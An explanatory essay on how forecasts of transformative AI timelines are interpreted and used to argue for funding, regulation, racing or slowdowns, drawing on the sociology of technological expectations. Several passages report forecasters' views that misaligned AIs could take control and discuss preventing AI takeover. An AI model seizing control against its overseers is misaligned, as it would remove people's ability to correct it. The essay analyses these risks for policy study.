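# How forecasts of transformative AI timelines are used to justify calls for action

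## What a timeline forecast says and what it leaves out

A timeline forecast is a prediction of when artificial intelligence will reach a specified level of ability or have a specified effect on the world. AI researchers, company executives, professional forecasters and campaigners publish such forecasts, and many use them to call for donations, investment, career changes, new laws, a faster national programme or a halt to development. Whether such a call makes sense depends partly on exactly what the forecaster predicted, which public discussion often leaves out.

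### The milestone

Transformative AI, the broadest of the common terms, means AI that would affect society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. Superintelligence means AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

None of these terms has a settled threshold. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the American research organisation RAND, lists eight definitions in use. OpenAI's charter requires a system to outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". A group of researchers drawing on psychology divides intelligence into ten domains, such as memory and reasoning, and on that scale the 2025 model GPT-5 scores 57 percent. Modellers of transformative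 AI often look for a tenfold acceleration in economic growth. A system could pass every test of ability and still not produce that acceleration for years.

Small changes in how a milestone is defined can move its forecast date by decades. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. One question asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and the pooled answers gave an even chance by 2047. Another asked when machines could do the work of any occupation better and more cheaply, and the pooled answers gave an even chance by 2116. A machine that can do every task can presumably do every occupation, so the second date should be no later than the first. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, suspects that the phrase "full automation of labour" in the occupations question led some respondents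 to think of actual use, although the survey told them to consider only feasibility. Whatever the reason, the 69-year gap reflects the wording of the questions far more than any dispute about the technology.

Other gaps exist because the forecasts predict different things. Sarma and colleagues separate three stages: a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it; then people deploy it widely; then it measurably changes productivity, jobs or security. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right. The length of time between stages is disputed. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into sector-wide productivity gains, while ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, published by AI as Normal Technology in July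 2026, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued that the last phase, in which people reorganise work around the technology, takes decades and has not really started even in software engineering.

*Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists six things that people measure when they talk about timelines, ranging from the first system with some particular ability, through AI taking over AI research, to the deaths of all humans. One is the "point of no return", after which human decisions can no longer change the outcome. This date may also matter to someone who wants to act in time, and it could come well before any change that the public would notice. None of the median dates given below refers to it.

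### Reading the probabilities

A careful forecast is a probability distribution over the years in which transformative AI might arrive, with some probability left for "never". Suppose a forecaster gives 20 percent to arrival in 2028 and 10 percent to each of the next three years, then spreads the remaining half thinly over later decades and "never". The mode, or most likely single year, is 2028. The median, the year by which arrival becomes as likely as not, is 2031. The forecast also gives an 80 percent chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by the end of 2028. An advocate can accurately quote the mode to argue for urgency or the 80 percent to argue for calm.

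*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a detailed story of how superhuman AI might arrive, and many readers took its title as a prediction of the year. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note explaining that 2027 had been the year they considered most likely at the time of publication, and that their medians were somewhat later.

Conditions can change a forecast's meaning as much as the choice of mode or median. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median expert's date for AGI as 2050, with a 25 percent chance by 2039 and a 75 percent chance by 2065. Those figures assume that, before 2100, more than half of the panel will agree that AGI exists, which the median expert gave an 80 percent chance. Multiplying the two answers gives about a 20 percent chance of AGI by 2039, 40 percent by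 2050 and 60 percent by 2065, so the unconditional median lies somewhere between 2050 and 2065. This calculation is rough, because the median answers to the two questions need not come from the same person. "Experts expect AGI by 2050" is therefore slightly too strong a summary.

Forecasts can also be conditional on what people do. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, forecast that AI able to replace human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) adds the condition "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". The forecast therefore describes a world in which nobody heeds the group's own call to slow down. If governments or companies did heed it and such AI did not arrive in 2027, the forecast would be neither confirmed nor refuted, because its condition would not have been met. For most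 of their analysis, Sarma and colleagues make a similar but less visible assumption that investment and technical progress will continue.

A group's median year also leaves out how uncertain each member is and how much the members disagree. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) analysed earlier answers from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel and found that about half of the total variation came from each expert's own uncertainty and about half from disagreement between experts.

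### Where the dates come from, and how far apart they are

Forecasters have five main ways of arriving at a date. Trend extrapolation extends a measured curve, such as the length of the software tasks that AI can complete. Quantitative models add causes to the curve, for instance the supply of computing power or the help that AI gives to its own development. Expert surveys ask a large number of researchers for their estimates, usually a year or more apart. Forecasting panels put questions at short intervals to a standing group, which may include "superforecasters", people with excellent records on shorter-range questions. Companies' own statements draw on information that outsiders lack: Anthropic, for example, reported that AI completed 26 percent of its internal AI research and development with only high-level supervision in August 2026, against 1 percent five months earlier, according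 to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*

None of these methods has a track record of predicting when AGI will arrive, because it has never happened, and skill at predicting next year's events may not carry over. Sarma and colleagues nevertheless find that surveys, prediction platforms and models have all moved towards earlier dates. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the community's median forecast for AGI moved from about 2070 in 2020 to about 2033 in early 2026, though the criteria used are less demanding than many definitions of AGI.

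By late 2026, the published estimates still differed by decades. The table includes the view of Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, as the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel reported it in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026).

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, Forecasting Research Institute | April–May 2026 | AGI: commercially available AI that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | Median 2050, if most of the panel agrees before 2100 that AGI exists |
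| Superforecasters on the same panel | April–May 2026 | The same | Median 2047, on the same condition |
| Ege Erdil, in Patel | November 2026 | "Full automation", with no definition given | Median 2040 |
| AI Futures Project, in Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher: a company would rather have only automated researchers than only the world's best human ones working without AI | Likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |
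| AI Futures Project, in Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% before 2028 |

Some of this spread exists because the forecasts use different milestones. AI could take over AI research in 2027 and still need years to master every office occupation at a competitive price, so a forecast of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 does not contradict a forecast of AGI in 2050. Erdil's "full automation" is hard to compare with either milestone. In an earlier interview about remote work, on the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2025, Erdil required AI to do "literally everything" that people can do remotely, which is a much stricter test than most of the work or even 90 percent of it. The forecasts also date from different times. The panel answered in spring, and the AI Futures Project revised its forecast in November, largely because of a new outside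 estimate of how fast Anthropic was progressing.

Differences in definition cannot explain the rest of the gap between the forecasts. The AI Futures Project gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually everything before 2028. The panel's median expert gives only a 25 percent chance that AI will meet a lower standard, outperforming a 90th-percentile professional at most tasks, by 2039, even assuming it does so this century. The panel also sets requirements on price and commercial availability, but these might account for a few years of the gap, hardly for more than a decade.

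Much of the remaining disagreement is about a feedback loop. Once AI can do AI research, it may build better AI, which does the research faster still. If this compresses years of progress into months, people call it an intelligence explosion. Erdil told Patel that the main question was whether the loop could run for long on a fixed stock of computing power and little new data, and he considered the evidence too weak for high confidence. He gave about a 20 percent chance of an explosion before 2029 that yields AI more competent than any human expert, while Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project gave more than 50 percent. The two agreed that this was not a huge difference and that either figure called for a serious plan. Their views look much less compatible when compared by their headline years, 2040 and 2027.

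### Forecast, scenario, promise and call

People who argue from timelines usually make other kinds of statements besides forecasts, and each kind needs different support. A forecast gives the probability that something will happen by some date, and later events can be evidence for or against it.

A scenario is a connected story about how things might go. It can be useful without being probable, just as defence planners prepare for attacks they do not expect. Each added detail makes the story less likely to come true exactly as told. Kokotajlo and colleagues described *AI 2027* as "one of many possible futures", wrote two endings for it, and said it was "not a recommendation or exhortation". They also said they were aiming for predictive accuracy, so the work sits between a scenario and a forecast, and confusion about its title is understandable.

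A promise is an offer of a future benefit, or of escape from a future harm, in exchange for support now. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. The claim has dates but no probability, because "could" is compatible with a 5 percent chance and with a 90 percent one. Amodei also called for slower improvement of AI models, so that work on the risks could keep up. The hope of cures is a reason to build the technology, and his call is about how fast to build it.

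No forecast contains a call for action. As Sarma and colleagues point out, knowing that an event has a 20 percent chance of happening gives a decision-maker little information about whether a particular action would change that chance. A call for action also requires a view about what works, what burdens it would impose and who should bear them.

Careful authors keep these elements separate, though readers may not. In September 2026 more than 20 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, published a paper on the intelligence explosion. As Stan reported in *The window for action may close* (2026), they cited tentative extrapolations suggesting that AI could carry out months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. They also described an explosion that might follow, raised the prospect of earlier medical cures, and asked governments to prepare. The mid-2028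 date applies to the research projects, so anyone who applies it to the explosion is making a new forecast, one not found in those extrapolations.

A speaker can fit all of this into one sentence. Kokotajlo told Patel in November 2026 that unless "we substantially slow down the AI companies", we will probably "lose control", with misaligned AIs (systems whose goals conflict with what people want) "running the show in a couple years".

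The words "probably" and "in a couple years" express the forecast, while the scenario is a brief description of AIs in command. The forecast's milestone is loss of control, which is further along than any ability in the table. The forecast assumes that AI will soon take over AI research, that progress will then accelerate sharply, and that the resulting systems will be both misaligned and able to take charge. If each step had an 80 percent chance given the ones before it, the chance of all three would be 51 percent, so "probably" requires a good deal of confidence in every step.

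The sentence describes a loss of control if nobody slows the companies down. It only implies that slowing them down would prevent this, though a listener will naturally hear that promise. The promise needs its own argument, because a slowdown helps only if people use the extra time to make the systems safe. The call is for "we" to slow the companies substantially, and "we" could mean the companies themselves, the governments that might regulate them, or the podcast's listeners.

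## How expectations about technology attract money and commitment

A prediction about a technology can change what people do long before anyone can check it. Companies hire, ministries start programmes and students choose subjects partly because of what they expect. The sociology of expectations studies how this happens. It belongs to science and technology studies, the field that examines how society and technical work shape each other. Early research on expectations looked mostly at biotechnology, nanotechnology and other new industries, and researchers have since applied the same approach to AI companies.

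The Dutch scholar Harro van Lente laid much of the groundwork for the sociological study of expectations about technology in his 1993 doctoral thesis. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006), a journal editorial that van Lente co-wrote, helped to establish the approach. *A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) describes it as a shift from "looking into the future to looking at the future". Researchers who take this approach ask who made a forecast, who acted on it and what changed as a result, rather than whether it will come true.

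### From promise to requirement

Van Lente studied how engineers and companies choose what to develop when they cannot calculate what will succeed. In interviews and at conferences, he found that their urgency often came from competition over something that looked promising, whereas the usual explanation is that they find a problem and look for a solution. His resulting theory, the promise-requirement cycle, has five steps. His 1998 study with Arie Rip illustrates them with membrane technology, which uses filters to separate liquids and gases.

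The cycle starts with a vague claim that a technology could do something valuable. Borup and Konrad (2004), in *Expectations in nanotechnology and in energy*, speak of "diffuse pictures about possible worlds". Promoters of membranes, for example, tied their claim to the broader belief that technology brings progress. Most decision-makers in industry and government already held that belief, so they only had to decide which technology to back, and membranes were a plausible candidate.

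The promise of a technology becomes a shared agenda when other people begin to plan around it. In the case of membranes, engineers and managers asked what Shell was planning, what programmes Japan had and how far companies in California had got. They took each sign of interest elsewhere as evidence that the technology mattered.

The promise then becomes a requirement, as others expect engineers to do what they had only said they could do, and a company or country that stays out has to explain why. People in the membrane field talked about missing the boat. Van Lente connects this pressure to what he calls a mandate, under which society lets engineers decide which technologies are promising and blames them if the country falls behind.

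A requirement can justify a budget, so managers or ministries set aside money and shield the project for a while from demands for quick returns. In this "protected space", researchers have to turn the vague promise into specific functions, for example by stating which substances a membrane should separate and at what cost.

Finally, people compare the results with the requirements and make a new promise for the next round. Repeated rounds can bring the promises closer to the work, though Borup and Konrad note that this does not always happen. The cycle can run inside one laboratory, across a research field or in national policy.

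Funded work also makes the original promise easier to believe. Once membrane laboratories and programmes existed, newcomers could cite them as proof that the technology was real. One interviewee reasoned that membranes must be worth attention because someone from a university was now writing their history.

None of this requires anyone to lie or be foolish. A company can reasonably treat its competitors' interest as evidence if they know something it does not. But if the companies are all watching one another, the interest of ten of them may rest on a single original claim. Van Lente and Rip's interviews are good evidence of how people reasoned, but they cannot show how much these people would have spent on membranes without the promise, because some of the interest surely came from the technology's merits.

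Adding a date to a promise probably strengthens the pressure to join in. A manager who hears that membranes will be important can still wait, but the words "within five years" show how soon waiting will become a mistake.

### Self-fulfilling promises and self-defeating warnings

A statement is performative when it helps change the situation it describes. On a University of Nottingham blog, Nerlich (2017) explained that portraying the future in a certain way sets off actions, such as investments, "which pull those futures into the present". Naming a field can have this effect. The name "nanotechnology" put existing work in materials physics, chemistry and biochemistry under one heading that funders could recognise.

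A performative statement can raise a great deal of money and still turn out to be wrong, so it need not be self-fulfilling. The sociologist Robert Merton gave the classic example of a self-fulfilling prophecy in 1948. A rumour that a bank will collapse leads depositors to withdraw their money, and the withdrawals bring the bank down. Belief is enough to cause the collapse because a bank's survival depends on its depositors' confidence.

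Early support can give a technology a lasting advantage, although it needs more than belief to succeed. In *On the economics of techno-scientific promises*, the French scholar Pierre-Benoît Joly gives four reasons, taken from the economist Brian Arthur: other technologies are developed around the favoured one, production gets cheaper with scale, users learn to use it better, and it becomes more useful as more people adopt it. Unfunded alternatives fall behind. Joly's example is agricultural research, where the commitment to genetically modified crops shut out promising ecological methods. The success of a promised technology therefore does not prove that it was the best choice.

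High expectations can attract money to a technology without producing the promised result. In the early 1990s, they brought a lot of money into xenotransplantation, the transplanting of animal organs into people, and a leading British company foresaw clinical trials in 1996. But the human immune system continued to reject pig organs. AI probably falls somewhere between this case and a bank run, in which the belief that a bank will fail can make it fail. Expectations attract funding for computing power and researchers, which can bring a milestone forward, but investors' confidence cannot make an unsuitable method work.

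People who issue warnings usually hope that others will act in time to keep their predictions from coming true. Joly touches on this in discussing climate change, where the prospect of an unacceptable and irreversible future can govern what people do now. The early literature has no account of warnings as detailed as van Lente's account of promises, perhaps because promises were more common. Borup and Konrad observed that positive expectations seemed to outweigh negative ones in most fields of science and technology.

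A warning is harder to judge afterwards than a promise. A promise has failed if the cure does not arrive by the promised date, but when a predicted disaster does not arrive, the warning may have worked or may have been wrong all along. Sometimes people can tell which. If a town raises its flood wall after a warning and the river then rises, engineers can compare the high-water mark with the height of the old wall to see whether the warning saved the town. If governments slowed AI development and no catastrophe followed, a comparable measurement would be much harder to find.

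Promises and warnings can also strengthen each other. In *Hope Against Hype*, Brown (2003) argues that extravagant hopes for biotechnology encouraged extravagant fears, since both assume the technology is enormously powerful. Joly describes a similar escalation over nanotechnology. Public debate turned to human enhancement and "grey goo", a hypothetical mass of self-copying machines, although these had little to do with most laboratories' research.

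### An urgent problem and a credible promiser

According to Joly, the basic message of a promise is "You have a problem and I have the solution", and it works best when many people already consider the problem urgent and have reason to believe the person making the promise.

The problem a technology is meant to solve helps make its promise legitimate, which for Joly means giving people a reason to accept limits on their later choices. Money spent on one technology is not available for another, so promoters often have to argue that the alternatives are inadequate. In the 1980s, promoters presented genetically modified crops as the solution to world hunger, and molecular biologists described conventional plant breeding as an old technology with little left to offer. By the time Joly was writing, promoters also presented these crops as a solution to global warming. It is reasonable to be wary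 when promoters change the problem but keep the same solution.

Promoters can create urgency by describing a race. A 2006 report for the European Commission said that Europe's way of life was under threat and called for large-scale action on research and innovation "before it is too late". Promoters can also appeal to moral duty. In 2004 the American under secretary of commerce for technology said that nanotechnology might, among other things, feed the hungry, restore sight and eradicate diseases, and concluded that it would be unethical to halt its progress. This argument infers a duty directly from possible benefits. To judge it, a listener would need to know how likely the benefits were, whether something else could deliver them, and what harm the technology might cause.

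A promiser's credibility depends partly on past achievements and partly on allies. Joly considers support from specialists in the subject one of the first conditions, because a promise without it will not survive opposition. Promoters can also gain credibility by presenting progress as a law of nature. Moore's Law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. This trend depended on companies continuing to spend heavily on better chips, though the name makes it sound inevitable. Extrapolations of AI progress rest on a similar assumption about continued spending.

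Joly and Le Renard (2021) later restated these two conditions, legitimacy and credibility, and called the people who craft such promises "promise entrepreneurs". They wrote that a successful promise makes the new technology appear "as a necessity—or something highly desirable".

Joly's account is plausible, but it rests mainly on prominent promises that attracted support. A proper test would also check whether promises that failed to attract support lacked an urgent problem or a credible promiser. Joly also describes how promoters tell investors that a technology is revolutionary but tell a worried public that it is nothing unusual. People who hear both versions may stop trusting them.

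### How people use past expectations

People who hear a new promise often remember earlier ones. Brown and Michael studied how people use these memories, through interviews with researchers, surgeons, regulators and others involved in xenotransplantation, and discussion groups with members of the public. They called recalling old expectations "retrospecting prospects", and using those memories to argue about the future "prospecting retrospects".

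The interviewees largely agreed about the past. Around 1990, new genetic techniques made it possible to give pig tissue some features of the human immune system. Many people thought this would overcome hyperacute rejection, the immediate immune attack on a foreign organ, and that the rest would be easy. Further immune barriers then emerged, and most of the optimism disappeared.

The interviewees disagreed about whether embryonic stem cells, the great hope at the time, would run into the same problems as pig organ transplants. A kidney surgeon expected stem cells to meet fewer obstacles, because putting a pig's kidney into a person was "unnatural" and went against basic biology. A researcher at the Roslin Institute, where scientists had cloned Dolly the sheep, expected stem cells to hit the "same brick walls" and thought the need to raise money was causing the hype.

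The surgeon and the researcher drew opposite lessons from the same failure because they explained it differently. If the biology of pig organs caused it, stem cells might avoid the problem, but if the cause was the way scientists compete for money, it would affect every new field. Similarly, when people compare AI forecasts with earlier ones that failed, an earlier failure counts against a new forecast only to the extent that whatever caused the failure is still present.

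Brown and Michael linked these disagreements to the "certainty trough", an idea from Donald MacKenzie's 1990 history of nuclear missile guidance. MacKenzie found that the people who produced technical knowledge were relatively uncertain about it, since they had seen how much could go wrong in their tests. People who used the knowledge without producing it were more certain. Outsiders, such as supporters of a rival technology, were also uncertain. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from the work, the users form the trough in the middle.

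The stem-cell interviews seem to fit this pattern. The Roslin researcher, who was close to the laboratory work, was more doubtful than the surgeon, who would have used the results. But Brown and Michael called their evidence a "small fieldwork snapshot" and had to qualify the model in two ways. Scientists seeking investment often sound very certain, because the same person acts as a researcher in the laboratory and as an entrepreneur in front of investors. The trough also narrows over time, as users discover the problems for themselves.

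These qualifications are sensible, but they make the model difficult to refute, because anyone applying it can class a doubtful scientist as a researcher and a confident one as an entrepreneur. The model also describes confidence rather than accuracy. People close to the work may be the first to see difficulties, but they may also be the first to see progress, especially at AI companies with unreleased systems. It helps to ask what a forecaster has seen first-hand and is trying to obtain, though the answers will not show whether the forecast is right.

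### Hype and disappointment

Borup and Konrad describe hype-disappointment cycles, in which expectations about a technology gain strength and then more or less suddenly lose their power to drive and coordinate people. The expectations may later grow again, in much the same form or a new one.

Brown repeats van Lente's explanation of why these collapses can be so abrupt. Advocates who admit a problem risk losing the support they need to solve it, so they make stronger claims as doubts grow, until they can no longer keep up the effort. Brown argues that British xenotransplantation followed this course. Its advocates found it increasingly hard to cover up poor results in animals with talk of limitless supplies of organs. Then the drug company Novartis withdrew its funding from the British firm Imutran almost overnight, just as leaks appeared about concealed negative findings.

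When a technology falls short of its promises, the people who made them often lose less than the people who believed them. Brown and Michael point out that entrepreneurs can profit from an early rise in share prices and move on to another field, leaving investors, patients and public bodies with the losses. In Iceland, the genetics company deCODE attracted wide support with talk of new medicines and profits from the population's genetic data. Many Icelanders invested large sums in its shares, which had lost more than 90% of their original value by the time Brown was writing.

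Promises of new treatments can also let patients down. Members of a discussion group for people with Parkinson's disease told Brown and Michael that they kept hearing about breakthroughs that then disappeared. One suggested that researchers should publish early results in medical journals and make no general announcement until a treatment was 12 to 18 months from use. This would have spared patients some disappointment but made it harder to win their support for the research.

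The best-known model of hype is the "hype cycle", which the consultancy Gartner sells to clients as a guide to how mature a technology is and when to adopt it. In this model, interest in a new technology rises to an early peak, falls into a "trough of disillusionment" and then recovers more slowly as the technology proves useful.

Technologies may not generally follow this curve. Dedehayir and Steinert (2016), in *The hype cycle model*, looked for it in Gartner's own technology databases and found inconsistencies with the company's reports. Van Lente, Spitters and Peine (2013), in *Comparing technological hype cycles*, compared internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductivity, and concluded that patterns of hype "vary a lot". These doubts matter because the model has a prominent influence on investors' decisions, according to Badenhorst, Mashabane and colleagues (2025).

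Joly's objection is mainly moral. If disappointment is a natural phase that every technology goes through, nobody has to explain why a particular promise failed or answer to the people who relied on it. The curve also discourages people from studying failed promises, though they might learn from them.

Brown and Michael noticed that people treat high expectations as a sign that a field is young, and then use its youth to explain the high expectations, which is circular. Similarly, people can be sure that expectations have reached Gartner's peak only after they have fallen. Someone who says in 2026 that AI is at the peak of the hype cycle is predicting a fall, and needs evidence other than the curve.

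### Why a persuasive forecast may still be correct

The main weakness of the sociology of expectations as a way to judge forecasts is that a claim can mobilise people and also be true. Projections of climate change have led governments and companies to spend large sums, and the evidence for them is very strong. Membranes also proved useful. Reverse osmosis, which pushes water through a membrane, is now a standard way to desalinate seawater. Brown and Michael were careful not to predict which technologies would succeed. Readers would be mistaken to infer that a forecast is wrong just because it helps its author raise money.

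A forecaster's interests affect how much weight the forecaster's word deserves. Suppose there is a 90 percent chance that a company would announce that AGI was five years away if this were true, and an 80 percent chance if it were false. A listener who thought the claim 50 percent likely before the announcement should raise that only to about 53 percent afterward. If the chance of the company making the announcement when the claim was false were only 10 percent, the listener should move to 90 percent. This calculation applies only to the announcement. If the company also publishes a test that outsiders can repeat, the result of that test does not depend on the company's motives.

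Sceptical forecasts have uses too. Brown and Michael argue that the Roslin researcher's doubts about stem cells both described the field and helped to hold back the people promoting it. Similarly, a forecast that AGI is several decades away can support a decision to leave a budget or a law unchanged. Any objection to a forecast on the grounds that it is useful to someone would therefore apply to this one as well.

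The choice of cases may also make promises look less reliable than they are, because scholars in this field have been especially interested in disappointment. The Expectations Network, a research group they set up in 2002, says in *About the network* that early hype is "often vastly disproportionate to eventual outcomes". Yet two of their favourite examples, gene therapy and transplants from animals to humans, later revived. American regulators approved a gene therapy for an inherited form of blindness in 2017. In 2022 surgeons in Maryland transplanted a genetically modified pig heart into a patient, who lived for about two months. In 2025 American regulators cleared formal trials of pig kidneys.

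The optimists of the early 1990s were therefore badly wrong about when these treatments would arrive, though less wrong about whether they were possible. The delay still mattered to anyone who had relied on the dates. An investor who needed a return by 2000 would have lost money, and a patient who needed a kidney in 1996 could not have waited for the trials.

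## The steps from a date to a demand

Knowing when transformative AI may arrive does not tell anyone what to do about it. Suppose campaigners ask a government to set up an agency that can inspect the most advanced AI models, because transformative AI may arrive within six years. Passing a law, hiring specialists and training them would take four years. Written out in full, the campaigners' argument has five premises:

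1. Transformative AI may arrive within six years.
2. Much is at stake when it arrives.
3. A working inspection agency would improve the outcome.
4. The agency would take four years to set up.
5. Waiting would cost more than starting now.

If all five claims are true, the government should start now. Evidence for an early date supports only the first. The campaigners still have to show, for instance, that inspectors would notice dangerous faults and that officials would act on the inspectors' reports.

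Whether waiting costs more than starting depends on how likely the AI is to arrive in particular years, and a little algebra shows how.

### When starting now beats waiting

Let F(t) be the chance that transformative AI arrives within t years of today. L is the lead time, w is the number of years the government might wait before starting, and B is the value of having a working agency when the AI arrives.

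If the government starts now, the agency will be ready in L years. It will be in time only if the AI arrives after that, which has a probability of 1 − F(L). If the government waits w years first, the probability falls to 1 − F(L + w). The difference between the two is F(L + w) − F(L), so starting now beats waiting when

[F(L + w) − F(L)] × B > what waiting saves.

The expression in square brackets is the chance that AI arrives when an agency started early would be ready but one started late would not. The start date makes no difference if AI arrives before even the early agency is ready, or after the late one is. Waiting saves something because the government can use the money and staff elsewhere in the meantime. It may also find a cheaper method or learn that it does not need the agency.

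In this invented example, the lead time is four years, the possible delay is two years, and being ready is worth 100 units. Three advisers, Ana, Ben and Carla, disagree about when AI will arrive.

| Adviser | Chance of arrival within 4 years | Chance of arrival within 6 years | Gain from starting now | If waiting saves 3 units | If waiting saves 6 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 70% | 80% | 10 units | Start | Start |
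| Ben | 8% | 12% | 4 units | Start | Wait |
| Carla | 95% | 97% | 2 units | Wait | Wait |

Ana and Ben disagree greatly about the date, but both should tell the government to start now if waiting saves 3 units, while only Ana should if waiting saves 6.

The median date does not determine the answer. Ben's median could be 15 years away or 50, and the answer would be the same as long as his chances for years four and six stayed at 8 and 12 percent. People with the same median can also reach opposite conclusions. Suppose Ben and a colleague both have a median of 15 years, but the colleague is almost certain that AI will take at least ten. If the colleague puts only half a percentage point of probability between years four and six, starting now gains half a unit, so the colleague should wait even when waiting saves only 3 units.

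Carla expects AI soonest but has the least reason to rush the agency, because it would probably be too late whenever the government started. Even if work began immediately, the agency would have only a 5 percent chance of being ready in time, which makes starting now worth 5 units, compared with 30 for Ana and 92 for Ben. If the agency cost 20 units, Carla should oppose it and look for something that could work within months, such as lending inspectors from an existing regulator. Very short timelines therefore support acting quickly, but not necessarily by starting a slow project.

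The formula leaves out several complications. A half-trained agency might still be useful, and the value of being ready may depend on when AI arrives. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, considers the second of these by comparing futures in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. It estimates that preventing an AI takeover would be worth 30 to 50 percent more in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case, partly because institutions would have longer to prevent a few people from seizing extreme power. On the upper estimate, reducing the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 case would do as much good as reducing it by 1.5 points in the 2027 case. These figures must then be weighted by how likely each date is. Forethought presents the method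 as rough, and the estimates rest partly on political judgements, including the view that greater Chinese influence would make the future worse.

The formula also treats the arrival date as fixed. This is reasonable for a proposal for an inspection agency, which would probably not change the date much, but not for a proposal to speed up or halt AI development, which is meant to change the date.

### Why one date can support racing, preparing or stopping

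People who agree on when AGI will arrive may disagree about what happens next. In Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal*, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra imagines that AI can do all the intellectual work of scientists and engineers by mid-2028, and asks how many years of technological progress, at the old human pace, each calendar year would then bring. On one view, AI would improve itself for some months and then produce centuries' worth of technology within months, weeks or days. Others expect this to take years, because machines would also have to take over the physical work of making chips and robots. Cotra suspects that most people who doubt the catastrophic risks expect progress to continue at roughly its old pace. They could therefore accept the 2028 date without accepting that much is at stake.

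The case for racing assumes that a small lead would bring decisive power. Cotra considers this probable if a six-month lead in AI means a lead of centuries in weapons technology, but it would be much less plausible if six months meant slightly better drones. The case also assumes that rivals would not agree to slow down together and that the winner could control the AI, since coming first is no advantage if haste makes people lose control of it.

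People who want to prepare for future AI systems need to believe that they can identify useful measures before seeing those systems. They also assume that development will continue, or at least might. A government could reasonably set up an inspection agency while negotiating a halt, since the negotiations might fail.

Those who want to stop or slow development have to show that enough countries would comply and that people would use the extra time well. Cotra's example of a good use is spending a year or two getting used to the technology of 2100 before having to deal with that of 2200. People can make this case without expecting transformative AI soon. Toby Ord, a researcher at Oxford University, told the podcast host Robert Wiblin in July 2026 that transformative AI was as likely to arrive after 2038 as before. He still supports a moratorium on superintelligence, arguing that nobody has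 shown that it would be safe or that anyone has the legitimate authority to create it.

The possible benefits of AI can be an argument for speed even without a rival. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, first compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it, counting only the interests of people alive today. Bostrom assumes that they have an average of 40 years left. With superintelligence, medicine might hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which would raise the average to about 1,400 years. If a launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it increases life expectancy when

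(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true whenever x is below about 97 percent. The result depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 percent.

Bostrom then adds the option of delaying the launch while safety research reduces the risk. The best delay depends on the initial risk and how quickly it falls. A short wait is enough if the risk falls very fast. If it hardly falls, waiting usually achieves little while people continue to die of other causes, although when the risk is also extremely high, the best choice in the model is never to launch. The longest waits make sense when safety improves slowly but steadily. The best delay is typically shorter than ten years, unless the risk is very high at first and safety research reduces it only slowly. The model does not depend on a forecast of when superintelligence will become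 possible, because it starts at that point.

Bostrom's most important premise is the moral choice to count only existing people, which leaves out everyone who might live later if humanity survives. In a 2003 paper that did count them, he showed that even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely. People who agree on every date and every risk could therefore still disagree about whether to launch.

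### Which problems can wait for better AI

The fifth premise, that waiting is worse than starting now, may be false if AI will soon do the work better than people can. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) describes a sceptic who holds an extreme version of this objection, that only alignment is worth working on now. In the sceptic's view, if superintelligence is misaligned, it will take over and no other preparation will matter, and if it is aligned, it can solve the remaining problems for us.

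MacAskill and Moorhouse partly agree. They see limited value in searching for new drugs by hand if AI is about to make the search much faster, and little need for most people to prepare for nanotechnology, which they expect late in an intelligence explosion. But they argue that work on many other problems cannot wait.

Some problems could arise before any AI can solve them. For example, a small group might use moderately advanced AI to seize control of a country. If it succeeded, a later superintelligence would help everyone else little, because the group would control it.

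Other opportunities may disappear early. Governments are already setting rules for autonomous weapons, and these could affect how many countries later build drone armies. Even superintelligence might not speed up some work much, since countries need years to negotiate treaties and officials need time to learn. Political leaders usually serve terms of several years, so today's elections and appointments may determine who is in charge when superintelligence arrives.

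The most unusual example is an agreement that is possible only while nobody knows who will win. The United States and China might each prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of the world's power and resources to a 20 percent chance of all of them. The average share is the same, but further gains matter less to a country that already has a fifth of everything, so the guarantee is worth more. Once one country has won, it no longer has this reason to share.

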